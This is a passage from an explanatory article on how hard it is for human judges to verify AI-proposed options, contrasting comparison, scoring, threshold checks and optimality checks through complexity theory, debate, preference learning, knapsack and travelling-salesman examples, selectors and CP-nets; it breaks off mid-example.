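# Verifying AI-proposed options: comparing two options versus checking that one is the best

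## Four ways to judge an option, and what each costs

People now ask AI systems for whole pieces of work, such as a program, a proof, a treatment plan, or the layout of a warehouse. Somebody then has to decide whether to use the result, usually in far less time than it would take to redo the work. This is part of what AI safety researchers call *scalable oversight*, the problem of how people can supervise systems whose output is too long or too difficult for them to evaluate unaided. The amount of work can differ enormously depending on whether the person has to decide if a plan is better than another, good enough, or the best there is. Computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require, makes some of these differences precise.

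### Two designs for a delivery network

Suppose a parcel company wants to open eight depots and has 40 sites to choose from. It asks an AI system for a network: which sites to rent, which customers each depot serves, and in what order each van visits its stops. The system comes back with two designs. Design A costs €4.1 million a year, design B costs €3.8 million, and the company has €4 million to spend. Each design is an *option*, a complete proposal that somebody can accept or reject. The AI system is the *proposer*, and the company's planner, who has an afternoon to look at the designs, is the *judge*. Assume too that the planner has a trustworthy spreadsheet that works out the yearly cost of any finished design. (This is a generous assumption. For many real proposals nobody has such a spreadsheet.)

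*Comparison* means deciding which of two given options is better. The planner runs both designs through the spreadsheet and prefers B. The planner would still prefer B if A had cost €41 million and B €38 million, so a manager who hears only "B beats A" does not know whether the company can afford B or what a third design might have cost.

*Scoring* means giving a single option a value on a fixed scale, without comparing it to another option. Here the score is €3.8 million a year. Exact scores on a shared scale are very useful because the planner can compare any two of them and check any one against the budget. A score like "seven out of ten for resilience" is less useful, because it helps only if the judge means the same thing by seven every time. With either kind of score, the planner still doesn't know how designs that nobody has drawn up would score.

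A *threshold check* tests whether one option meets a stated standard, such as a yearly cost of at most €4 million. B passes and A fails. The planner cannot use this check to rank two designs that both pass, or to tell whether the company is overpaying, since a network costing €2.5 million a year would also pass.

An *optimality check* tests whether any possible option is better than the given one. To confirm that B is the best, the planner must show that no network costs less than €3.8 million, including designs that nobody has proposed. There are 76,904,685 ways to pick eight sites from 40, and a single van with 20 stops can visit them in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. The best option is not necessarily good enough, because in a more expensive city even the cheapest possible network might exceed the budget.

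*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates the same gap with a choice of holiday. A traveller who asks where to go and hears only "Alaska" has no obvious way to tell whether a better answer exists. If someone else suggests Bali and the traveller prefers it, then Alaska was not the best answer, but the traveller still doesn't know whether Bali is.

### How complexity theorists measure cost

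Complexity theorists measure how hard a problem is by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows with $n$, the length of the problem's description. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if it never takes more than $c \cdot n^k$ steps, for some fixed numbers $c$ and $k$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes the usual convention, the Cobham–Edmonds thesis, which equates "feasible" with "solvable in polynomial time". It also points out that this convention counts an algorithm that needs $2^{1000} \cdot n$ steps as feasible, though nobody could ever run it, and one that needs $2^{0.000001n}$ steps as infeasible, though it would be quick on any input likely to come up in practice.

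The basic classes sort yes-or-no questions.

**P** contains the questions that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time. "Does design B cost less than design A?" is in P if each design's cost is a sum of listed items, because an algorithm can add up both lists and compare the totals.

**NP** contains the questions whose "yes" answers come with a *certificate*, a reasonably short piece of extra information that lets an algorithm confirm the answer in polynomial time. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem with a budget. Given a list of towns, the distances between them and a limit $b$, is there a round trip through every town, visiting each once, of length at most $b$? Finding such a trip may be very hard. Anyone who already has one can add up its legs and be done. In symbols, a question $X$ is in NP if there are a polynomial $p$ and a polynomial-time test $R$ such that

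$$x \in X \iff \exists y \text{ with } |y| \le p(|x|) \text{ and } R(x,y),$$

where $x$ is the particular case (these towns, this limit), $|x|$ is its length, and $y$ is the certificate.

**coNP** contains the problems whose "no" answers have certificates. For example, "Is every round trip through these towns longer than $b$?" belongs to coNP because a single trip of length $b$ or less proves that the answer is "no". The formula is the one above with "for every $y$" in place of "there exists a $y$". The planner's optimality check, "Does every possible network cost at least as much as B?", has the same form, since one cheaper network proves that the answer is "no".

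Every problem in P is also in both NP and coNP. Most complexity theorists expect that P differs from NP and that NP differs from coNP, but nobody has proved either. Many conclusions about what is hard to check depend on one or the other of these conjectures.

A much larger class, **PSPACE**, contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and coNP. The natural examples come from games, such as whether the first player can force a win from a given Go position on an $n \times n$ board, with a cap on the length of the game. The first player can force a win if there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on until the first player wins.

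Some questions are *complete* for their class. A question is complete for NP, or NP-complete, if it is in NP and every other NP question can be translated into a case of it in polynomial time. NP-complete questions are the hardest in NP in the sense that a fast algorithm for one would give fast algorithms for every question in the class. The travelling salesman problem with a budget is NP-complete. So is *satisfiability*, or SAT, the question of whether some choice of values for true-or-false variables makes a formula that joins them with "and", "or" and "not" true.

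Complexity theorists also use an imaginary black box called an *oracle*, which answers any question of a certain kind in a single step. They use it to study what would become feasible if those answers took almost no computation.

### Modelling the judge as an algorithm

Irving and colleagues connected this to people when they proposed *debate*, a way of training AI systems in which two of them argue opposite sides before a human judge. To analyze debate mathematically, they replaced the human with $H$, an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm that takes a statement and returns true or false. They gave the AI systems unlimited computing power, so the judge is the only computational limit in the model.

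They could then ask which questions a given arrangement can settle. If $H$ answers the question $q$ on its own, the arrangement covers P. If an AI system supplies an answer $x$ and $H$ only has to check it, the arrangement settles questions of the form "there is an $x$ such that $H(q, x)$ is true", which is NP. They prove that with two opposed systems and many rounds of argument, it reaches PSPACE. The model is attractive because it turns the vague hope that a weak judge might supervise a much stronger system into something one can prove or refute. In the NP case, $H$ makes a threshold check by looking at one answer and saying whether it qualifies, whereas the traveller choosing between Alaska and Bali compares two options.

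Irving and colleagues describe these results as "analogies only". *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, an online post, sorts several oversight schemes by the class of problems they can handle. It explicitly assumes that a human can reliably solve any problem in P and nothing beyond it.

Taken literally, that is false in both directions, as one commenter on the post pointed out. People can solve any SAT puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, even though SAT is NP-complete, but they cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, even though multiplication is in P. In the commenter's words, "Complexity classes impose scaling limits; humans have resource limits". A class describes how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with its size, while a person has limited time to solve one case of a fixed size. Another commenter added that membership in P guarantees only that a fast algorithm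 exists. For example, a program that prints a stored proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs in constant time, but writing that program requires already having the proof.

The delivery network shows how much size matters. Leave the van routes aside and count only the choice of sites. A planner who has to pick two depots from five sites faces ten possibilities, and can price all ten and find the cheapest before lunch. That is a complete optimality check, done by hand. With eight depots and 40 sites, pricing every choice at one per second would take about 890 days without sleep. A computer that prices a billion choices a second would get through that list in under a tenth of a second, but with 20 depots and 100 sites the same computer would need roughly 17,000 years. (Cleverer methods than listing every choice exist, so these figures illustrate growth and are no lower limit on the work.)

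Cognitive scientists ran into the same difficulty when they tried to draw conclusions about the brain from complexity theory. Mole (2025), in *Computational Complexity*, gives the example of checking whether a set of sentences is logically consistent, which may be infeasible for arbitrary sets but is easy for sets small enough to hold in working memory. Mole also warns that the standard complexity classes describe the worst case, and that the worst cases used in the proofs may be nothing like the cases people meet. Theorists have shown that certain questions about Tetris are hard by building block sequences that encode hard logic problems, but we learn little from this about the random sequences that players get.

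So the polynomial-time judge is a poor description of a person. The post's author defended the proofs more modestly, as something like analogies that help compare the theoretical power of different schemes, and this seems about right. A complexity result can't show whether the planner can finish a particular check by five o'clock, but it can show that one kind of check will outgrow another as proposals get longer. That matters when AI systems can produce ever longer proposals and people have no more time to read them.

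Later models account for human time more directly. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about formal models of debate, describes treating human judgement as an oracle that answers yes or no in one step, then counting how many times a procedure has to consult it. The post gives the example of reviewing the research on caffeine and learning. An AI system could follow most of the instructions alone, but deciding whether a study has "clear methodological flaws" requires human judgement, so each such decision takes one query. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier work had not analysed how much human oversight is needed in practice. It uses a finer measure, the number of bits the judge must read from the problem and the debate transcript.

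This is an improvement, since the number of queries at least reflects somebody's time. But each query counts as one step, however hard it is, so "Is this study clearly flawed?" and "Is this the cheapest possible network?" count the same if the theorist allows both. The answers also have to be right, or their errors have to average out. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* reports that the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have both identified systematic human error as a weakness of debate.

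### "Verification is easier than generation"

Most of these schemes rely on the idea that verification is easier than generation. A textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, says scalable oversight is viable only if this holds. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) calls a version of the idea fundamental to using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, namely that identifying or criticising the correct answer should be easier than producing it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) limits the assumption to "many tasks we want to solve", for which evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the right behaviour. Whether the idea is true, and for which tasks, is disputed.

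Training on human preferences is useful when judging a behaviour is easier than producing it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained AI systems on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot necessarily demonstrate it, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. The contractors could also answer that the clips were equally good or that they could not compare them, and they typically took three to five seconds to answer. The researchers used these answers to train a *reward model*, which predicts which behaviour people will prefer, and then trained the robot to earn high predicted reward. The backflip took about an hour of human time.

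Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over numerical scores on purpose, because they found that people gave comparisons more easily in some domains and that comparisons were just as useful for learning. The choice has a mathematical consequence. If $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ are the total rewards that the model assigns to clips A and B, then it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

$$\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}.$$

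Rewards of 1 and 0 give a probability of about 73%, as do rewards of 101 and 100, because only the difference counts. The data cannot determine where zero is, so the researchers had to set the average reward to zero themselves. A reward model built this way can rank behaviours, but the comparisons do not show how high a reward must be for a behaviour to be good enough.

Preference training needs the slogan to hold for comparison, so picking the better of two clips has to be easier than producing a good one. Other uses of the slogan involve different kinds of judgement. In the model of Irving and colleagues, $H$ verifies a proposed answer with a threshold check. Leike and colleagues write about "evaluation of outcomes", which could mean scoring, comparison or a threshold check. They also leave open whether "easier" refers to labour, the number of insights required, or computational complexity.

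The ambiguity is clearest in Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, an essay arguing that AI systems will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. Wei's criteria for a verifiable task include being able to check any given solution within seconds and to rank many solutions by quality. One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side 1. Given an arrangement, a computer can quickly confirm that the eleven fit, measure the outer hexagon, and score the arrangement or compare it with another. But these checks do not establish that the outer hexagon is the smallest possible, which the problem requires.

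Leike and colleagues say their assumption fails for tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions. They say it holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. The planner's last question, "Is design B the best possible network?", is a yes-or-no question. If the AI system answers only "yes", the planner still has to do all the work of checking that answer. An explanation would help only if someone can write one short enough to check.

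## Why comparing two options can be easy when proving one best is hard

Whether anyone can write a short explanation of why a network is the best possible depends on the logical form of the claim. Let $v$ be a function that gives each option's value. (For costs, put a minus sign in front, so that higher is still better.) Assume that an algorithm can compute $v$ in polynomial time, that it can also check whether an option obeys the rules, such as eight depots and every customer served, and that options are at most polynomially longer than the description of the problem. "A is better than B" then means

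$$v(A) > v(B),$$

and the judge settles it with two evaluations. "A is optimal" means

$$\text{for every permitted option } B:\quad v(B) \le v(A).$$

Checking that A is the best is in coNP because the claim covers every permitted option. A single permitted B with a higher value is a certificate that A is not the best, and the judge needs only one more evaluation to confirm it. It doesn't matter how long the search for B took, or whether the finder is honest.

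No equally simple method proves that A is the best. Finding an option worse than A doesn't prove it, because A could still be only the millionth best. Some problems have short certificates of optimality, such as those that a theory called duality provides for linear programs, but nobody knows of a kind that works in general. The argument so far has used only the three assumptions about $v$ and the options, and no unproved conjecture.

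### A packing problem small enough to finish

A crate holds 17 kg, and there are four items to choose from, weighing 6, 5, 4 and 3 kg. Each item is worth €1,000 per kilogram. The packing {6, 5, 4} is worth €15,000 and the packing {6, 5, 3} is worth €14,000, and both fit. The judge can rank them in one step, without adding up the values, because they differ only in the last item and 4 is more than 3.

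To prove that 15 is the best possible, the judge has to rule out every packing worth 16 or 17. Each of the four items is either in or out, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 packings.

| Items packed | Number of packings | Total weight and value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 7, 8, 9, 9, 10, 11 |
| 3 | 4 | 12, 13, 14, 15 |
| 4 | 1 | 18 (too heavy) |

No total is 16 or 17 kg, so {6, 5, 4} is optimal. There is also a quicker proof. All four items together weigh 18 kg, which is too much, so every permitted packing leaves out at least one item. The lightest item weighs 3 kg, so no permitted packing exceeds 15 kg. A judge would want this kind of short explanation from an AI system.

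It works because of the particular numbers, though. Suppose the crate holds only 12 kg and someone proposes {6, 5}, worth 11. The packer now has to leave out at least 6 kg, and this packing leaves out 7. To prove it best, the judge would have to show that no group of items weighs exactly 6 kg, which is the same sort of puzzle as the original. Here the 6 kg item alone is such a group, and leaving it out gives {5, 4, 3}, which fills the crate exactly, so {6, 5} was not the best.

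Each extra item doubles the number of packings, so with 50 items there are about $1.1 \times 10^{15}$. Comparing any two of them still takes at most about a hundred additions.

As with the depots, there are faster methods than trying every possibility. One method splits 50 items into two groups of 25, lists the roughly 34 million totals that each group can produce, sorts the lists, and finds the pair that fills the crate best. When the weights are modest whole numbers, it is even faster to go through the items one at a time and keep a list of the totals reachable so far. For a 17 kg crate, that list never has more than 18 entries. For 50 items and a 1,000 kg crate, the method takes about 50,000 updates, so a planner can prove a packing optimal almost instantly. This method becomes impractical when the weights have many digits, because each extra digit makes the range of possible totals ten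 times as large. The hardness proof below relies on those cases.

### Why a general shortcut is unlikely

Checking whether a packing is optimal is *coNP-complete*, meaning it is among the hardest questions in coNP, just as NP-complete questions are the hardest in NP.

The proof starts from Subset Sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some numbers in a list of positive whole numbers add up to exactly a target $T$. For each number in the list, we make an item whose weight and value are both twice that number. We then add one special item of weight and value $2T - 1$, and let the crate hold a total weight of $2T$. The question is whether packing only the special item is optimal.

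Nothing else fits beside the special item, since it leaves room for 1 and every other item weighs at least 2. A packing without the special item has an even total, so it can beat $2T - 1$ and still fit only if its total is $2T$. This happens exactly when the original numbers for the packed items add up to $T$. So the special item alone is optimal if and only if no group of the original numbers adds up to $T$.

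If the numbers are 6, 5, 4 and 3 and the target is 17, the doubled items are 12, 10, 8 and 6, the special item weighs 33, and the crate holds 34. The best packing of doubled items that fits is worth 30, so packing the special item alone is best. If the target is 15, the special item weighs 29, the crate holds 30, and {12, 10, 8} beats the special item by one. A judge who could quickly check whether a given packing is optimal could therefore quickly solve any Subset Sum puzzle, and so any problem in NP.

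A similar argument applies to the travelling salesman problem. *NPC Pill #2*, a short online note, proves that checking whether a given tour is as short as possible is coNP-complete. The author later learned that Christos Papadimitriou and Kenneth Steiglitz had already proved this in their 1982 textbook *Combinatorial Optimization*. The proof uses $n$ towns and sets the distance between two towns to 1 if a road joins them and to 2 otherwise. Suppose we are given a route that visits every town once and uses only roads, but no road joins its last town to its first. Returning to the first town adds 2, so the tour has length $n + 1$. Any shorter tour would have length $n$ and use only roads. So the given tour is as short as possible exactly when no round trip by road visits every town once. *NPC Pill #2* completes the proof by showing that deciding whether such a round trip exists remains NP-complete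 even when the open-ended route is given.

In both constructions, the judge knows from the start that the option is within one unit of the best. The special item is worth $2T - 1$ and nothing can be worth more than $2T$, and the tour has length $n + 1$ and no tour is shorter than $n$. So a judge can be certain that an option is almost the best, but deciding whether it is the best is still coNP-complete. If one unit doesn't matter, the judge can accept the option.

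Optimality checks are hard in this way for other problems as well. Armstrong (2002), in *A Local Search Algorithm Approach to Analyzing the Complexity of Discrete Optimization*, proved that "global verification" is NP-complete for several of them. (The class is NP when the question is whether a better option exists, and coNP when it is whether the given option is the best.)

### What these results assume

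The completeness proofs don't rely on any conjecture, but the conclusions people usually draw from them do. For example, if P differs from NP, no algorithm can check every packing for optimality in polynomial time. If P equalled NP, every coNP question would also be in P, and all these checks could be done in polynomial time.

The claim that some optimal packings have no short proof of optimality relies on the conjecture that NP differs from coNP, which is stronger than the conjecture that P differs from NP. The stronger conjecture arguably matters more to someone who relies on an AI system for explanations. If P differs from NP but NP equals coNP, proofs of optimality might be extremely hard to find, but every optimal packing would have a short one, and a powerful enough proposer could supply it. If NP differs from coNP, some optimal packings have no short proof, so no proposer, however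 capable, could supply one for every packing.

P versus NP was still open in December 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* on the blog Computational Complexity. Fortnow believes that P differs from NP but does not expect to see a proof "by man or machine". He adds that even if they differ, existing programs may work well on the cases people care about.

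The shortest tour through Sweden shows that existing programs can verify optimality in a large case, though only with a great deal of computation. On a University of Waterloo website, the team that computed the tour reports that verifying that no shorter one exists took 84.8 years of processor time, spread over many machines, whereas adding up the legs of the finished tour takes a fraction of a second. The verification did not produce a proof that a person could read through, and the team thinks it unlikely that anyone will ever construct one that could be checked completely by hand.

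### The refuted hypothesis about exponential time

Until October 2026 many theorists relied on a third and stronger conjecture, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. P ≠ NP rules out polynomial-time algorithms for NP-complete problems, but it allows algorithms that are only slightly slower. According to ETH, there is a fixed $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs $2^{cn}$ steps, where $n$ is the number of variables. 3-SAT is the version of satisfiability in which the formula is a list of conditions on three variables each. Theorists used ETH to derive exponential lower bounds for many other problems, including Clique, which asks for a large group of people who all know each other.

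ETH is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic followed with *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found that paper's core algorithm ten days earlier with no human input. The notation $2^{o(n)}$ means the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of $n$. Both companies published versions of their proofs for the proof checker Lean.

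ETH can therefore no longer support claims that checking optimality must take exponential time, but those claims could still be true, as Fortnow pointed out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The new algorithm also doesn't speed up the two checks discussed here. The best known methods still take roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps for Subset Sum and $2^n$ for the travelling salesman. Translating either problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears. For example, if 100 items became 10,000 variables, even an algorithm that takes $2^{v/50}$ steps for $v$ variables would need $2^{200}$ steps, more than the $2^{100}$ needed to try every packing.

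The refutation also changes nothing in practice for 3-SAT, at least so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from OpenAI's own parameters that the algorithm simply tries every possibility for inputs below $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer's memory could hold an input of that size.

The coNP-completeness results still hold, because they depend only on polynomial-time translations between problems, like the doubling trick above, and not on ETH.

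### Checking only the nearby options

A judge who can't rule out every rival might settle for ruling out the similar ones. Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1988) describe the general scheme, which assigns each solution a "neighborhood" of solutions that are in some sense close to it. In algorithm design, a solution is called *locally optimal* if no solution in its neighborhood is better. For the travelling salesman problem, a classic neighborhood is the set of tours that differ from the given one in two legs.

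This can take very little work. A van that leaves the depot, makes 20 stops and returns drives 21 legs. There are 189 ways to remove two legs that don't touch and reconnect the pieces differently, compared with 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders for the stops. For each of the 189, the judge only has to compare the two new legs with the two old ones, so a person with a distance table could check them all in an afternoon.

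However, the judge may learn little from a local check. In the 12 kg crate, {6, 5} passes because every remaining item is too heavy to add, and swapping one packed item for one unpacked item always lowers the total. Reaching the better packing {5, 4, 3} requires taking one item out and putting two in, so the check misses it. The loss here is one unit out of twelve, but it can be much larger in the travelling salesman problem. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz proved in 1977 that, unless P = NP, any local search for this problem whose individual steps take polynomial time will end at tours arbitrarily far from the optimum on some maps. Their result allows any table of distances, so it does not mean local search does badly on ordinary road maps.

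A claim about every option is not always hard to check, because for some problems a local check is enough. Suppose the parcel company wants to connect its eight depots with data cables as cheaply as possible, using seven of the 28 possible links. There are 262,144 ways to connect them. If no exchange of one cable for another lowers the cost while keeping the depots connected, the network is the cheapest possible. There are at most 147 exchanges to consider. Local and global optimality coincide here because of the problem's structure, and mathematicians only have to prove this once. A judge who knows the theorem can check by hand that a network is the cheapest.

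In other cases even the local check takes a lot of computation. Allowing bigger changes, say $k$ legs at a time, makes the check more informative but gives it far more to search. On a tour of 200 towns there are 19,700 two-leg changes, but about $2 \times 10^{16}$ ways just to choose which ten legs to remove. When $k$ reaches the number of legs, the neighbourhood contains every tour and the local check becomes the optimality check. Marx, in *Searching the k-change neighborhood for TSP is W[1]-hard*, gives evidence that, under standard assumptions, no general method can find the best tour in the neighbourhood without essentially searching all of it. W[1]-hardness is evidence that no algorithm can keep the power of $n$ in its running time fixed as $k$ grows. Like coNP-completeness, it comes from translations between problems, so it still holds after the refutation of ETH. The refutation does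 remove ETH's support for sharper estimates, such as the claim that the simple $n^{O(k)}$ method for finding $k$ people who all know each other is essentially the best possible.

### What a series of comparisons buys

Comparisons are a good way to choose among options that are already available. Suppose the AI system offers the planner 1,000 networks. The planner compares the first two, keeps the better one, compares it with the third, and so on through the rest. This takes 999 comparisons, and in general $n - 1$ comparisons find the best of $n$ options. No method based on comparisons alone can guarantee finding the best with fewer, because each of the other $n - 1$ options has to lose at least once and each comparison produces only one loser.

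The guarantee holds only if the comparisons are accurate and *transitive*, which means that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Both conditions are met if the planner reads the costs off a reliable spreadsheet, since numerical order is transitive. They can fail if the planner compares designs by overall impression. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The winner after two comparisons then depends on which pair the planner compares first. C wins if the planner starts with A and B, A wins if the planner starts with B and C, and B wins if the planner starts with C and A.

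As with Alaska and Bali, even perfect comparisons give no information about options outside the pile. If the 1,000 designs all use different sets of sites, they cover about 0.0013% of the 76,904,685 ways to choose eight sites from 40. Applying the same procedure to every possible option would identify the best one, but $n$ would then be the number of all possible options, which means 15 comparisons for the four-item crate and about $10^{15}$ for 50 items.

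Intransitive comparisons make claims about the whole field even harder to check. When there are cycles, there may be no option that beats all the others. In the mathematics of tournaments, a weaker kind of winner called a *king* beats every other option either directly or by beating something that beats it. Every tournament has at least one king. *The Complexity of Kings* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Watanabe, 2005) studies tournaments between all strings of a given length, where a fast algorithm decides each match. It constructs one in which recognising a king is complete for a class called $\Pi_2^p$, whose questions have the form "for every $y$ there is a $z$ such that…". Complexity theorists generally expect such questions to be harder than those in coNP. So a judge might be able to decide any single match quickly and still have no feasible way to tell whether a given option is a king.

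### Choosing well without knowing what is good enough

In all the examples so far, the judge compares two options by computing their values, so the judge could also have checked either of them against a fixed standard. Alan Selman showed that these abilities can come apart completely. In 1979 Selman introduced the *P-selective* sets, which are sets that have a *selector*. Let $A$ be the set of candidates that qualify by some standard. A selector for $A$ is a polynomial-time function $f$ such that, for any two candidates $x$ and $y$,

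$$f(x,y) \in \{x, y\}, \quad\text{and if } x \in A \text{ or } y \in A, \text{ then } f(x,y) \in A.$$

The selector always picks one of the two, and if at least one qualifies, it picks one that does. If neither qualifies, it may pick either. *Beautiful Structures* (Hemaspaandra, 2014) compares this to a fork in the road where there may be treasure down one path, both or neither. A traveller with a selector always takes a path with treasure if there is one, but doesn't learn whether there is. *Open Questions in the Theory of Semifeasible Computation* (Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra, 2005) describes the selector's choice as the one to pick if you had to bet on one of the two being in the set.

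In one of Selman's examples, a fraction qualifies if it is less than a fixed real number $r$. The selector picks the smaller of two fractions, which it can do without using $r$. Given 3/7 and 5/12, cross-multiplying gives 36 and 35, so 5/12 is smaller. If 3/7 is less than $r$, then 5/12 is too, so 5/12 is a safe choice whatever $r$ is.

Now let $r$ be a number that no algorithm can compute. For example, suppose all computer programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the $i$-th binary digit of $r$ is 1 if program $i$ eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it stops, so no algorithm can find all the digits of $r$. But an algorithm that could tell whether any given fraction is less than $r$ would reveal the digits one by one. The first digit is 1 exactly when 1/2 is less than $r$, a test against 1/4 or 3/4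 then gives the second digit, and so on. (No fraction can equal $r$, because the digits of a fraction are computable and those of $r$ are not.) Therefore no algorithm can decide which fractions are less than $r$.

Comparing two fractions takes two multiplications, while checking one against the threshold is impossible in general, even with unlimited time. This is proved and doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any other conjecture. A judge could correctly pick the smallest of a million fractions and still have no general method for finding out whether it qualifies. The standard is artificial, since nobody will ask an AI system for a fraction below an uncomputable number. But it shows that being able to reliably pick the better of two options doesn't guarantee being able to tell whether the winner is acceptable.

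The judge lacks a reference option, meaning one it knows qualifies. If it knew that $x$ qualifies and the selector preferred $y$ to $x$, it could conclude that $y$ qualifies too. A planner who knows that last year's network met the budget can likewise approve any design that costs less, without knowing the budget. For the fractions, one reference is enough at each length, namely the largest fraction of that length below $r$. Every other fraction of that length qualifies exactly when it is smaller than this reference.

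Ker-I Ko proved in 1983 that something similar holds for every set with a selector. For candidates written with $n$ bits, about $n$ well-chosen references are enough to recognise every candidate that qualifies. The proof treats the selector's choices among the qualifying candidates as a tournament, in which some candidate loses at least half of its matches. The proof adds that candidate to the list of references, removes it and everything that beat it from the tournament, and repeats with those that remain. There are at most $2^n$ qualifying candidates and each round removes at least half of those left, so the list is complete after about $n$ rounds. A new candidate qualifies if it is on the list or the selector picks it over something on the list. A candidate that doesn't qualify never passes, because the selector always chooses the reference over it.

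The list exists for every set with a selector, but Ko's theorem doesn't give a way to produce it. For the uncomputable $r$, no algorithm can produce the references for every length, so someone would have to supply them. Having a selector is also a strong condition. *The Power of Self-Reducibility* (Hemaspaandra, 2019) includes an exercise to prove that satisfiability has a selector only if it is in P.

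## Problems in which comparing two options is itself hard

The comparisons so far have been easy because the judge could compute both values, or at least see which of two fractions was smaller. Often the judge can do neither, for example because an option is unfinished or its value depends on events far in the future. Comparing two options can then be as hard as finding the best one, and in one well-studied case it is harder.

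### Unfinished options

A fast selector for satisfiability would take two formulas and quickly return one of them, choosing a satisfiable one if either is satisfiable. Selman proved that no such selector exists unless P = NP, which shows how hard it can be to compare unfinished options. Hemaspaandra sets out the proof. Let $F$ be a formula with variables $x_1, \dots, x_k$, and suppose we have a fast selector. We use it to find out whether $F$ is satisfiable.

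1. Set $x_1$ to true in $F$, which gives a formula with one variable fewer, and then set it to false, which gives another. $F$ is satisfiable exactly when at least one of these two is, because any values that make $F$ true must set $x_1$ one way or the other.
2. Give both formulas to the selector and keep the one it returns. If either was satisfiable, this one is, so $F$ is satisfiable exactly when the formula we kept is.
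3. Do the same with $x_2$, then $x_3$, and so on.
4. After $k$ rounds there are no variables left, and we can work out whether the remaining formula is true or false. If it is true, the values we kept along the way satisfy $F$. If it is false, $F$ is not satisfiable, since otherwise the selector would have kept a satisfiable formula in every round.

With 50 variables, there are about $10^{15}$ ways to assign the values, but this method calls the selector only 50 times. The method runs in polynomial time, and satisfiability is NP-complete, so P would equal NP. Conversely, if P = NP, a selector can work out in polynomial time which of its two formulas is satisfiable.

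Here is the method on a formula with two variables:

$$F = (x \text{ or } y) \text{ and } (\text{not } x \text{ or } y) \text{ and } (\text{not } x \text{ or not } y).$$

Setting $x$ to true leaves "$y$ and not $y$", which no value of $y$ satisfies. Setting $x$ to false leaves "$y$", which can be satisfied, so the selector has to return "$y$". This formula is true only when $y$ is true, so the selector next has to return the option that sets $y$ to true. $F$ is therefore satisfiable, with $x$ false and $y$ true.

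If we add a fourth condition, ($x$ or not $y$), then setting $x$ to false also leaves "$y$ and not $y$", so neither formula is satisfiable and the selector may return either. Whichever it returns, the last formula is false, and we correctly conclude that the new formula is not satisfiable. The method needs this final check because the selector's output doesn't show when both candidates are bad.

Packing a crate works the same way. The 6 kg item should stay out of the 12 kg crate, because the best packing with it is worth 11 and the best without it is worth 12. But we learned this only by solving the rest of the problem twice, once with the item and once without it. A judge who could always answer such questions quickly could build an optimal packing one item at a time. That would solve Subset Sum quickly, so again P would equal NP.

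The difficulty of a comparison therefore depends on when the planner has to make it. If an AI system presents two finished delivery networks, the planner can price both. But if the planner must choose between renting a site by the port and one by the motorway before the system designs the rest of the network, the right answer depends on the best network that includes each site.

### Preferences stated as rules

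Sometimes the judge has no numbers at all, only rules about what somebody prefers. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, describe a way to write such rules down. A *CP-net*, or conditional preference network, consists of statements like "if the soup is fish, I prefer white wine", on the understanding that everything else about the dinner stays the same. One of their examples has three features:

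| Feature | Rule |
|---|---|
| Main course | Meat is better than fish |
| Soup | With meat, fish soup is better; with fish, vegetable soup is better |
| Wine | With fish soup, white is better; with vegetable soup, red is better |

The soup rule depends on the main course, and the wine rule depends on the soup. The network is *acyclic*, meaning that no feature depends on itself, directly or through other features.

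Finding the best dinner is easy with a method that Boutilier and colleagues call a *forward sweep*. The sweep starts with the feature that depends on nothing, gives it its preferred value, then moves on to the features that depend on it. Here that gives meat, then fish soup, then white wine. The sweep visits each feature once, so it takes time proportional to the number of features.

Meat, fish soup and white wine is the best dinner because any other dinner can be turned into it by going through the features in the same order and giving each one its preferred value. Every change along the way is an improvement. To check that a dinner is optimal, a judge only has to confirm that each feature has its preferred value given the features it depends on. If the kitchen runs out of meat, the sweep starts from fish and finds the best remaining dinner, which is fish with vegetable soup and red wine.

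Deciding which of two dinners is better can be much harder. The rules directly compare only dinners that differ in one feature. For any other pair, the judge has to look for a chain of single changes, each an improvement, that leads from one dinner to the other. If there is one, the second dinner *dominates* the first, meaning that it ranks higher in every ranking that agrees with the rules. Boutilier and colleagues prove that in an acyclic network one dinner dominates another only if such a chain exists.

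Suppose the two dinners are

- fish, fish soup and white wine, and
- meat, vegetable soup and red wine.

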